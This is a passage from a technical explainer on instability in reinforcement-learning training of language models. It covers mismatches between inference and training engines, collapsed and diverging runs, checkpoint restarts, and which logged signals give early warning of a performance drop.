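ScaleRL already includes protections against the mismatch, such as capped importance ratios. It also computes the logits in 32-bit precision, a fix the Chinese company MiniMax used after finding that the mismatch was especially large in the model's final layer. Adding this fix to an early version of the recipe raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished recipe it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a GRPO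 recipe after about 6,000. The smooth curves therefore show that developers can control these failures, but they don't show that the failures are rare without such measures.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a model, each on answers from a different stronger model. With a stable training recipe, all three ended with comparable scores despite their different starting points. A bad start can delay learning enormously in a bandit, but this experiment did not test a start from which success is very rare, because all three versions had first learned from good solutions.

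### How the runs failed

When Zheng, Lin and colleagues removed the ratio correction, training collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. This is the collapse that most resembles a policy entering a corner. In the failing runs of Ma and colleagues, entropy instead fluctuated and rose late in training.

Other runs failed because their updates were too large or invalid. In the REINFORCE comparison with VeXact, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) became abnormally large as the reward fell. One of Qi and colleagues' GSPO runs stopped learning after 1,200 steps because its gradient norm was no longer a valid number. Failures can also be less obvious, as when the Qwen3-1.7B run used the probabilities that vLLM had recorded and its reward fell to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss.

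Returning to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, does not always rescue a failed run. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that collapses under GRPO were often irreversible, even after they returned to a checkpoint, retuned the clipping and switched to other problems. Khatri and colleagues saw several GSPO runs diverge. Restarting from a checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model, but repeated restarts failed on the Scout model.

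This differs from lock-in in a bandit, where the policy can no longer sample the better action. A good checkpoint still solves problems, but either the same procedure derails it again or it already has damage that does not show in its score.

### Warning signs

Developers can log many signals during training, but few give much warning of a drop in performance. The table compares when each signal changed with when performance fell.

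| Signal | Run | Signal changed | Performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Around step 100 | Around step 300 |
| Mismatch between the engines over whole answers | Same run | Around step 300 | Around step 300 |
| Share of tokens whose probabilities differ more than twofold | Ma and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B | Above 10 percent after step 60 | Collapse at step 60 |
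| Divergence between new and old policies | VeXact comparison, Qwen3-1.7B with vLLM | Still flat at step 700 | Reward down from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650 |
| Gradient norm | Same run | After the reward began to fall | As above |

The divergence stayed flat because it compared the training engine with itself. Comparing the two engines directly is more informative. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch between them grew before every collapse in their tests, though they do not say how long before. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of answers that the length limit cuts off. In their smaller-batch runs, a share of 10 to 15 percent typically led to instability that the model did not recover from without intervention. In stable runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5 percent for most of training.

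Answer length gave the earliest warning, about 200 steps in advance, but it can also give false alarms. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the run with routing replay stayed stable even though its answers lengthened fastest at first. Entropy can also be misleading. When Khatri and colleagues trained the same model with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers, entropy fell along nearly the same path in both runs, but the larger batch led to much better benchmark scores.
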